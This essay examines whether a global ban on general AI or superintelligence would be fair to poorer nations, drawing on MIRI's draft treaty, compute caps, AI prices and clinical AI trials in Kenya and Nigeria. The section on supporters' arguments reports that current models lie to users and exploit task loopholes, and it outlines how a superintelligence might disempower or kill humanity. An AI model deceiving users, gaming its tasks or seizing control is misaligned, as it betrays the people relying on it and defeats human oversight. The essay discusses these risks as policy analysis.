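# Would a Ban on General AI Be Fair to Poorer Nations?

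## What a ban on general AI means and why poorer nations might object

A ban on general AI would be an enforced international prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people, or the general-purpose systems that lead to it. Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have called for one because they fear that nobody could control such a system. The main proposals would lift the ban once certain safety conditions are met. Companies in the United States and China do most of the leading work, but a ban would have to bind every country, including those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. These poorer nations would give up any benefits the technology might have brought them, probably under rules that others had written.

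Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or reading X-rays. General AI can do most of the mental work that people do. Superintelligence far outperforms humans at nearly all of it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect general AI to arrive before superintelligence and to speed its arrival, because a general system could take over AI research. Much of the dispute about poorer nations concerns general AI that falls short of superintelligence. Few people object to a program that reads X-rays, and the campaigners all want to hold back superintelligence, but the campaigners disagree about a system that could do the whole job of a doctor or an agronomist.

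A ban would also treat making a model differently from using it. Training is the computation that creates or changes a model. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, which determine the model's behaviour in place of rules written by an engineer. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model whenever someone asks it a question. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would cap the scale of training but leave people free to run existing models. Under such a rule, a hospital in Malawi could keep its current diagnostic model but would not get the better one that a company would otherwise have released next. That missed improvement is a forgone gain, meaning a benefit that people would have had without the ban.

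A ban usually lasts until some condition is met, a pause lasts for a set time, and a slowdown lets development continue at a limited speed. In practice, the terms overlap. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the best-known call for a prohibition, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same text as an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) uses "prohibition" and "pause" for the same policy. For a poorer country, the label matters less than how capable the rule lets AI systems become and how long it lasts.

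### What campaigners have proposed

The statement Russell signed is one sentence long. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it in October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it on the 22nd in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and proposes controllable tools for health, energy and education as the alternative. The signatories did not specify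 who would judge whether the two conditions had been met or what would happen to a country that ignored the prohibition.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, called in June for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement with mutual checks. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments could enforce it because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and the American firm Nvidia supplies most of the designs. The data centres that train the strongest models use as much power as a small city and are visible to satellites. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.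 Miotti wants governments to act soon because, within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware may make the work too easy to hide. Miotti (2026) repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. That month, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed appeals by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the AI race.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2027 scenario that ends in disaster, prefers a "verified slowdown". In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Axios' *First look* that delay gives society more time to prepare and solve the problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a commentator who contributed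 some of the plan's text, explains the steps. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They let companies train stronger models up to a ceiling, which the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human minds, then use systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Semafor called this a temporary pause.

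Poor countries would fare very differently under these proposals. The slowdown allows general AI and restricts only more advanced AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the economy would roughly double every year under it, but that figure comes from the planners' own scenario, in which the American government makes only good decisions. The 2025 statement forbids superintelligence and does not mention general AI. Scher and colleagues would stop earliest, before any general AI that could automate AI research, and they think the halt might last decades, so the complaint about forgone gains is strongest against their proposal.

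### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of a ban point out that a model gets its goals from training, not from engineers writing them line by line, and that even its developers cannot read the result. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens inside. Scher and colleagues add that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. A system with those faults and superhuman ability might permanently disempower humanity. It could also cause human extinction, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that took no account of them.

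Nobody knows how likely this is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such numbers are opinions about an event without precedent, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their own, gloomier view. But their case for a halt does not depend on that view, because they hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far higher than the risk governments accept from, say, the nuclear industry.

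The same reasoning explains why a ban would apply to countries that build no advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. So the halt has to cover every country. Supporters can fairly say that a ban protects the poor along with the rich, since human extinction would kill a farmer in Bangladesh as surely as a programmer in California.

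It is harder to say what poor people would give up for that protection. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, gives a condition under which a moratorium can serve a state's own interest: the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence must exceed the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. A poorer state cannot win supremacy, so it has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against its share of whatever benefits the winners pass on. The dispute over fairness is largely about the size of that share.

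### Three charges against a ban

Critics argue that a ban would deny poorer nations growth and better health, that people outside those nations would decide it, and that it would keep today's leaders ahead. Each objection could be true even if the other two are false.

The charge about growth and health assumes that general AI could come to do most of the world's inventing. If so, a halt would stop most future improvement in medicine and living standards, and the poorest people would lose the most from waiting. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty forgoes beneficial capabilities. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, gives two estimates of AI's benefits. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, and the International Monetary Fund that it could add about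 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next ten years. These estimates are far apart, and because both concern AI as a whole, neither measures what a ban on further training would take away. The World Bank's figure also depends on better electricity, connectivity and skills, all of which a country could pursue under a ban. One reader who replied to the essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* guessed that growth would still rise above 5 per cent a year if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, because people would go on adapting it to robotics and other uses. That is only a guess, but the charge does overlook that much of the gain from existing models has yet to reach anyone.

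The poor might also gain little from continued development. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, sketch three futures for the Global South under general AI. In the best, expert knowledge becomes cheap everywhere and where a person is born no longer matters. In the worst, rich regions no longer need the labour or markets of poor ones and bypass them. They think the most plausible future lies in between, where those already well placed grow richer and the rest slowly lose ground. They suggest that when AI systems allocate credit, insurance and contracts, they favour people with stable identities, traceable transactions and measurable output. A market trader who deals in cash has none of these and gets no loan, so the trader produces no records, and the next system has even less information about them. Lechuga López and Lara argue from present trends and do not test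 the hypothesis. If they are right, the poorest would lose less from a ban than its critics suppose.

Lock-in means that today's leading countries or companies keep a lead that others can no longer close. A ban could cause it by forbidding newcomers to train the models they would need to catch up, while the leaders kept the chips, the engineers and the strongest existing systems. Miotti's enforcement plan adds to this worry because, as Miotti describes it, Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain, so the states in the lead would also be able to punish anyone who tried to overtake them. Yet a limit on training restricts the leaders most, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. An unrestricted race could entrench the leaders even more, as in the worst of the futures that Lechuga López and Lara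 describe, where power is concentrated in a few regions that own the technology.

Most of the evidence for the charge about consent comes from the proposals. In the slowdown plan, the United States and China make the bargain and other countries join later. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. It adds that even this arrangement is not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues also put the two powers in charge at the start. At the Security Council in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing nations should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating.

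Development without a ban has the same problem. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies two essays that set out the AI industry's vision of the future. It finds that they feature poor and sick people in the developing world most prominently, but that these people have no part in deciding what general AI should be or which risks are acceptable. One signatory of the 2025 statement saw this as a reason to sign. *The perpetual technological cage* argues that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but only some will share the rewards.

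### Four standards of fairness

People who call a ban unfair may be using different standards. Someone who judges by total welfare approves of a ban if the sum of everyone's gains and losses is higher with it. Money already counts for more on this view when it goes to the poor, because a hundred dollars does more for a person who lives on two dollars a day. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, even when two benefits add equally to well-being. Suppose a ban spares a rich person three units of harm and deprives a poor person of two units of gain. Total welfare is one unit higher with the ban. If the poor person's units count double, the ban comes out one unit behind, since 3 − (2 × 2) = −1.

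Extinction complicates this calculation because rich and poor alike would lose everything. If the harm from waiting falls mainly on the poor while everybody faces the danger, giving extra weight to the poor makes the harms of a ban count for more relative to its benefits. A prioritarian would then need a higher probability of catastrophe to support a ban than someone who simply adds up welfare.

Consent concerns how a rule is made. A rule is legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept it, either because they had a say in making it or because of what it does for them. Even if a ban imposed by two governments saved every life on Earth, people could still have a grievance about how it was imposed. A right to development is a separate ground for objecting. In 1986 the United Nations General Assembly declared that every person and all peoples are entitled to take part in development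 and to enjoy it. If they have that right, it isn't enough to weigh the gains they would lose against a ban's benefits. Whoever blocks those gains also owes them a justification, and perhaps compensation.

The 2025 statement mentions consent only in the phrase "strong public buy-in", and the signatories did not say which public they meant. The accompanying poll, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), covered 2,000 American adults, of whom 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and said that the institute had, though it had polled only Americans. A later poll found about half of respondents in favour of pausing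 work on more powerful AI, according to Molotov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, but it covered only Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France.

People in some poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI than people in the West. GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society and Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern across 37 countries, with high levels of worry in the West. These surveys covered views about AI in general, so hopeful answers don't show opposition to a ban on superintelligence. Opinions can also change. Stanford HAI's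 *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that Indians' nervousness about AI rose 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the steepest rise of any country surveyed, while their excitement rose two points.

The signatories also ask for public support before the prohibition is lifted, but not before it is imposed. If they mean the American public, one of the most pessimistic populations in the Public First survey could prolong a ban that also binds the most hopeful. If they mean everyone in the world, Indians alone would outnumber Americans by about four to one.

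## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty: what poorer states could still do

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published their draft treaty in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and sets numerical limits that most campaigners leave open, so readers can check what a ban would stop a poor country from doing. The United States and China would sign first, so they would have settled most of the rules before a low-income country joined.

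### Limits on training and chips

Nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues limit the computation used in training. They count floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Their treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. The cap is 10²³ for post-training, which is any training a model receives after its main training, for instance to improve its Swahili. All further training of models older than the treaty counts as post-training. Runs of up to 10²² operations need no report. Anyone planning a larger run must report it beforehand, hand over the training code, let inspectors see the data and wait for approval.

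These caps are low. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about a million dollars. Two models that anyone can download took more than that, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI does not think that the models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. But nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

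Better training methods would make the cap less strict by the time it took effect. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years after the draft would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the time of the draft, which is more than either of those open models used. A month later, MIRI suggested that the rate might be 60-fold for matching abilities that others have already reached. The treaty's research rules are meant to stop this improvement once they come into force.

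The draft measures clusters of chips by their equivalent in H100s, which Nvidia makes for data centres. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster equivalent to more than sixteen H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

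### Who decides

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Both would have to agree before the Council could act, and either could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. The Council could admit more members, but Scher and colleagues expect these to be states with significant power or leverage over AI development, which few low-income countries have.

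Other members could take part in smaller ways. Each would send a representative to the division that defines restricted research. Any member could suggest an amendment, but it would take effect only if the Council agreed. All members could attend a review conference every three years. The Council might invite selected states to join its debates.

The voting rule matters most when somebody accuses a Council member of cheating. Any state may ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. If Kenya suspected that the United States was hiding a data centre, the United States could block both the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty, since the Council makes those findings too. If the two governments suspected Kenya, they could order an inspection and Kenya would have to open the site within 24 hours.

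MIRI's earlier version gave poorer states far more control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Every member had one vote in a conference that set policy and the budget. The council had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten that the conference filled by region. Any state could propose an amendment, and a single vote against it could defeat it. Scher and colleagues say that their two-member council reflects who holds power over AI and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to agree.

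Poorer states would save some money under the newer version. The earlier one charged every member on a scale derived from United Nations dues, while the newer one has the Council's members pay the coalition's regular budget. A low-income country outside the Council would therefore owe nothing for the central agency and have no vote over it. It would still have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and set up a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations.

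### What members receive and what others lose

Members may buy AI chips from one another, and the technical body reviews each sale with a presumption of approval. For chipmaking machines, both Council members, the United States and China, must consent to every transfer after judging how likely the buyer is to divert the machines or leave the treaty. A poorer member could therefore use AI chips under supervision fairly easily, but it would need American and Chinese permission to produce them.

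The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, while allowing enough to replace old ones and expand the supply modestly. Scher and colleagues give no rule for dividing a limited supply. Countries with few chips would have to bid against countries that already had many, and replacing old chips would tend to preserve the existing distribution.

None of the fifteen articles obliges a richer member to share money, chips or models with a poorer one. The preamble, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's, has the parties "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but this creates no duty to provide any. An appendix mentions pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without building their own programmes, as part of a scenario that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical and do not recommend. Under Article XIII, when the technical body tests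 a new model, other members get no access to it unless its owner agrees.

In a companion blog post that same month, MIRI proposed that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and that wealthier members should support lower-income ones with technical assistance and cost-sharing. It accepted that smaller countries are the most likely to hesitate, because monitoring costs weigh more on a small economy. This additional help is not in the treaty text, although the costs are.

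Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stay out of the treaty. Sales of other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones, would need authorisation. People in those countries could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, although Scher and colleagues say members could ban this too, along with access to AI models over the internet. MIRI adds that members could refuse to import AI services from non-members, whose existing chips would wear out in any case.

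Leaving would also be costly. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either surrender its large chip clusters to Council-approved facilities or make them permanently unusable. Article XV provides no compensation. A poor country that had spent scarce foreign currency on a data centre would lose it by withdrawing.

Members could respond to a state that seemed to be building superintelligence with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. A single member could act on credible evidence without the Council's prior approval. A state using force would have to publish its reasons, keep civilian harm low where practical and stop once the threat had ended. It could not take territory, and the Council would review each action.

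These powers could be used against people with no interest in superintelligence. Under Article II, members must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation aims to create it. They would have to assume this of a ministry that trained a farming chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Sanctions or a warning would normally come first, and an air strike seems very unlikely. Still, the ministry would have to prove to the two governments that wrote the rule that it was not trying to build superintelligence.

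### What a university in Malawi could do

Suppose Malawi has joined the treaty. Its government and a university want a system that answers questions about health, farming and schoolwork in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, and they have bought sixteen H100 chips.

They could start by running an existing open model. They would not have to tell anyone, because the draft does not regulate inference on a cluster of that size. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the ones already released for download. The university's access would be less secure if it relied on a company's private model, because the treaty would let the company keep selling access but would not require it to.

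The draft treaty allows this freedom because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do a large part of AI research, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Companies have released stronger models since August 2025. A treaty signed now might restrict the use of the best of them, and Malawi would then lose some access to existing technology as well as to future models.

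Next, the university might adapt its model to Chichewa. Engineers often estimate the computation for a training run as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. A model with 70 billion weights could therefore train on about 24 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations (6 × 70 billion × 24 billion ≈ 10²²). That is far more Chichewa than exists online, so the university would run out of text long before it had to report anything.

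The university's sixteen H100 chips could reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days at full capacity. Each performs 990 trillion operations a second at the standard precision, so together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. Real clusters do not run at full capacity, but Scher and colleagues get the same 7.3 days by assuming half capacity and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast. Bigger clusters reach the limits much sooner.

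| Operations | What changes above this number | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | 7.3 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ | Nobody may give a finished model this much further training | 73 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Nobody may train a new model without a special exemption | 2 years | 117 days | 12 days |

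The head of the technical body can also change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. A 73-day run that the university began lawfully might therefore become unlawful before it ended.

The third plan is to build a data centre. A hundred H100s would have cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. The university would give fourteen days' notice before importing them, wait for approval and place them in a declared facility. It would have to accept whatever monitoring the technical body chose, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and a mechanism that lets the Council switch the chips off remotely. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the university would have to power them down, and clinics that depended on them would lose service. The technical body could also tell Malawi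 to merge its clusters into fewer sites. Scher and colleagues do not find remote use overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way, but it would be harder for a university with an unreliable internet connection.

The university could use those hundred chips to train a national model from scratch in about four months, just within the 10²⁴ cap. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be present and approve the run in writing before it began. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for an answer. Under the earlier version, a run was automatically approved if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within thirty days. The university could use only training methods on an approved list.

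The finished model would probably be worse than DeepSeek-R1, which Malawi could download for free, so the cap would have little effect on the performance of the AI available to the country. But Malawi would lose some independence, because it would not be free to try a run four times the permitted size, which would cost perhaps $4 million, an amount a poor government or a donor could afford. Developers elsewhere would keep everything they had already trained, including the roughly 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI.

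The technical body could grant supervised exemptions from the 10²⁴ cap for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its head considers safe, although either Council member could veto them. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would need no exemption as long as it did not advance general abilities. A team in Malawi could therefore develop a program that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The Chichewa assistant is a harder case because a system that can discuss malaria, maize and algebra is general, even if its owners want it only for those subjects. Scher and colleagues mention neither education nor language among the exemptions.

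The research rules might also restrict work that poor countries have special reason to do. Members must not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body has banned. One restricted category is any training method for general-purpose AI that dramatically reduces the computing power needed to build highly capable systems. If a lecturer in Malawi found a way to train a good language model on little text and few chips, the method might fall into this category. The technical body could ban the work or class it as controlled, which would let it continue under monitoring.

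Most of what the university could afford to do would remain legal. It would lose more from companies elsewhere no longer releasing better models than from the limits on its own work.

### The price of using AI

A model that is too expensive to run does a poor country little good, but prices have been falling very fast. David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reports that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could get 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test at 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.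 A service that needed ten million answers of that difficulty a year would have paid $3 million at the first price and $4,000 at the second.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold, on a mathematics competition, to a thousandfold. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, so they do not show whether a cheap model answers a farmer's question in Chichewa as well as an expensive one.

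The treaty would limit several causes of the fall in prices. Scher and colleagues restrict research into better ways of making AI chips and into more efficient designs. They also limit the new models that have brought some of the largest price cuts, since a company could replace a large model with a smaller, equally good one only if it trained the smaller one within the caps. The treatment of cheaper ways to run an existing model is less clear. The treaty article mentions training methods and chips, but the commentary extends the ban to advances in inference algorithms.

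Some prices might still come down. Firms that host open models would go on competing, and companies could switch chips from training new models to running existing ones. That switch would increase supply at first, though a cap on chip production would eventually limit it. Scher and colleagues do not estimate the net effect. Roodman and Bye found that AI was getting cheaper six times as fast as computing power, so cheaper hardware probably accounts for only a small part of the fall. If research into new models and methods stopped, prices would probably fall much more slowly.

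How much this would hurt poor users depends on when the ban began. If governments had frozen development in January 2025, the ten-million-question service might still be paying about $3 million. If they froze it today, the service would pay about $4,000, so another 13-fold fall in price would save it less than $4,000. Staff and phone lines would cost far more than the model. For questions that cheap models already answer well, a slower fall in prices would matter little.

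The loss would be greater for tasks that only the newest and most expensive models can do. When a ban began, a poor hospital might not be able to pay for such a model, though a rich one could. Without a ban, the poor hospital would not have to wait long for one it could afford. In its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card lag the leading models by a year or less. The treaty would largely stop cheaper models from catching up in this way, so abilities that were expensive when the ban began could stay expensive for decades.

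MIRI cannot easily make an exception here, because the trend that helps poor users also makes the treaty harder to enforce. If the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch, and eventually an ordinary computer would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation 7.2-fold by itself. Methods that only make an old model cheaper to run are less of a threat, since they do not make it more capable. The technical body could allow research on such methods under monitoring, which would preserve at least some of the fall in price.

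### Why the authors want no exemptions

Scher and colleagues allow no exception for countries with few chips and no leading AI company, though such countries might reasonably ask for one. Their reason is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They acknowledge that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they think a single such failure with superintelligence would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

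An exempt country would also attract projects from elsewhere. A company in one country could hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, so the draft makes each state responsible for its part. MIRI worries that researchers would move to countries outside the treaty. It also worries that firms there could undercut firms that followed the rules, and that the undercut firms would then lobby their own governments to stay out. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours wherever it was built.

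These are good reasons not to exempt whole countries. They are weaker reasons to deny poor countries a larger allowance for small clusters, but even a hundred unmonitored H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap in four months. A government that accepts the danger would therefore have little reason to ask for different training limits.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to want the treaty once they understand that danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they concede that a leader might gamble on superintelligence if he or she believed it had a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They argue that the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. If a state still went ahead, they would support military force as a last resort.

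This will not persuade a government that thinks the risk is small. Scher and colleagues' case requires only a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and a poor country could accept that figure and still object to the treaty's terms. The need for universal limits does not explain why only two governments should have a vote, or why the articles should leave out help for lower-income members. MIRI's earlier version had the same training caps and gave every member a vote.

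## AI in clinics in Kenya and other low-income countries: the health gains at stake

Clinics with few doctors could lose a lot if companies stopped releasing better models. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per thousand people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In Kenya, much of the primary care is provided by clinical officers, who have three years of study followed by a year's internship and often have no senior colleague to consult. Across low- and middle-income countries, about 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. An AI assistant that checked each clinical decision might save some of these people, even without more doctors.

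### The Penda Health studies

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that handle more than a thousand visits a day. Its assistant, AI Consult, works inside the electronic record that clinical officers fill in during a visit. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes and a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines to GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers may skip a yellow signal but have to open a red one before going on, and they still make every decision.

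*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had an AI assistant. Independent doctors rated the notes, and by their ratings clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the assistant made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

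The effect on patients was much less clear. When Penda phoned them afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

Agweyu and colleagues, most of them from research institutes in Kenya and Britain, then ran a randomized trial in the same clinics. They randomly chose 52 of 103 clinical officers to receive the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per thousand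 patients to one more.

A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least within two weeks and in clinics like Penda's, which already audit their staff. A small benefit could still matter. If the central estimate of five fewer failures per thousand patients is right, Penda's clinics would have about 1,800 fewer failures a year. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions or deaths, and they decided not to extend the trial.

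In the trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used the assistant. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. But the assistant made no detectable difference to how officers diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition, or prescribed malaria drugs.

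Officers also often did not follow good advice. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and rejected it in almost a quarter. The experts judged 72 per cent of the officers' responses unjustified. A more capable model would not fix this unless it also changed how officers responded to its advice.

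Averages can hide rare cases in which the assistant matters a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a Penda clinical officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. A case like that would barely affect a fourteen-day measure of treatment failure.

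### Nigeria, Pakistan and Rwanda

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked AI advice against examinations of patients as well as the notes. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, read comments on it from an AI model (GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient, gave the actual treatment and graded the two plans, which were not labelled as original or revised. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia provided another check.

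The health workers liked the advice. They changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said the model had helped them give better care in 95 per cent of visits. The doctors found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans and judged the revised plans almost as bad. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell from 38.3 to 35.8 per cent, but tests of no clinical use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per hundred patients. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

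Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of these patients, without seeing the patients, disagreed and found far fewer errors in the revised plans. Their disagreement casts some doubt on the 16 per cent figure from Penda, because the doctors there were also judging notes. An assistant can help a clinician write notes that satisfy a reviewer without improving the patient's care. The academics may still have been right, since they had more training and seemed to put more weight on the long-term benefits of treating high blood pressure.

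The gains look largest in studies that don't involve live patients. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, 58 doctors worked through written cases after training in how to use AI. Those with GPT-4o scored 71 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 per cent for those with only conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the trial. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda and had experts score a sample of the answers. All five models they tested scored higher than local clinicians, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per answer, and the models they tried in Kinyarwanda did only slightly worse than in English. One of the five was the open model DeepSeek-R1, so a clinic could keep using AI of that quality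 under a ban.

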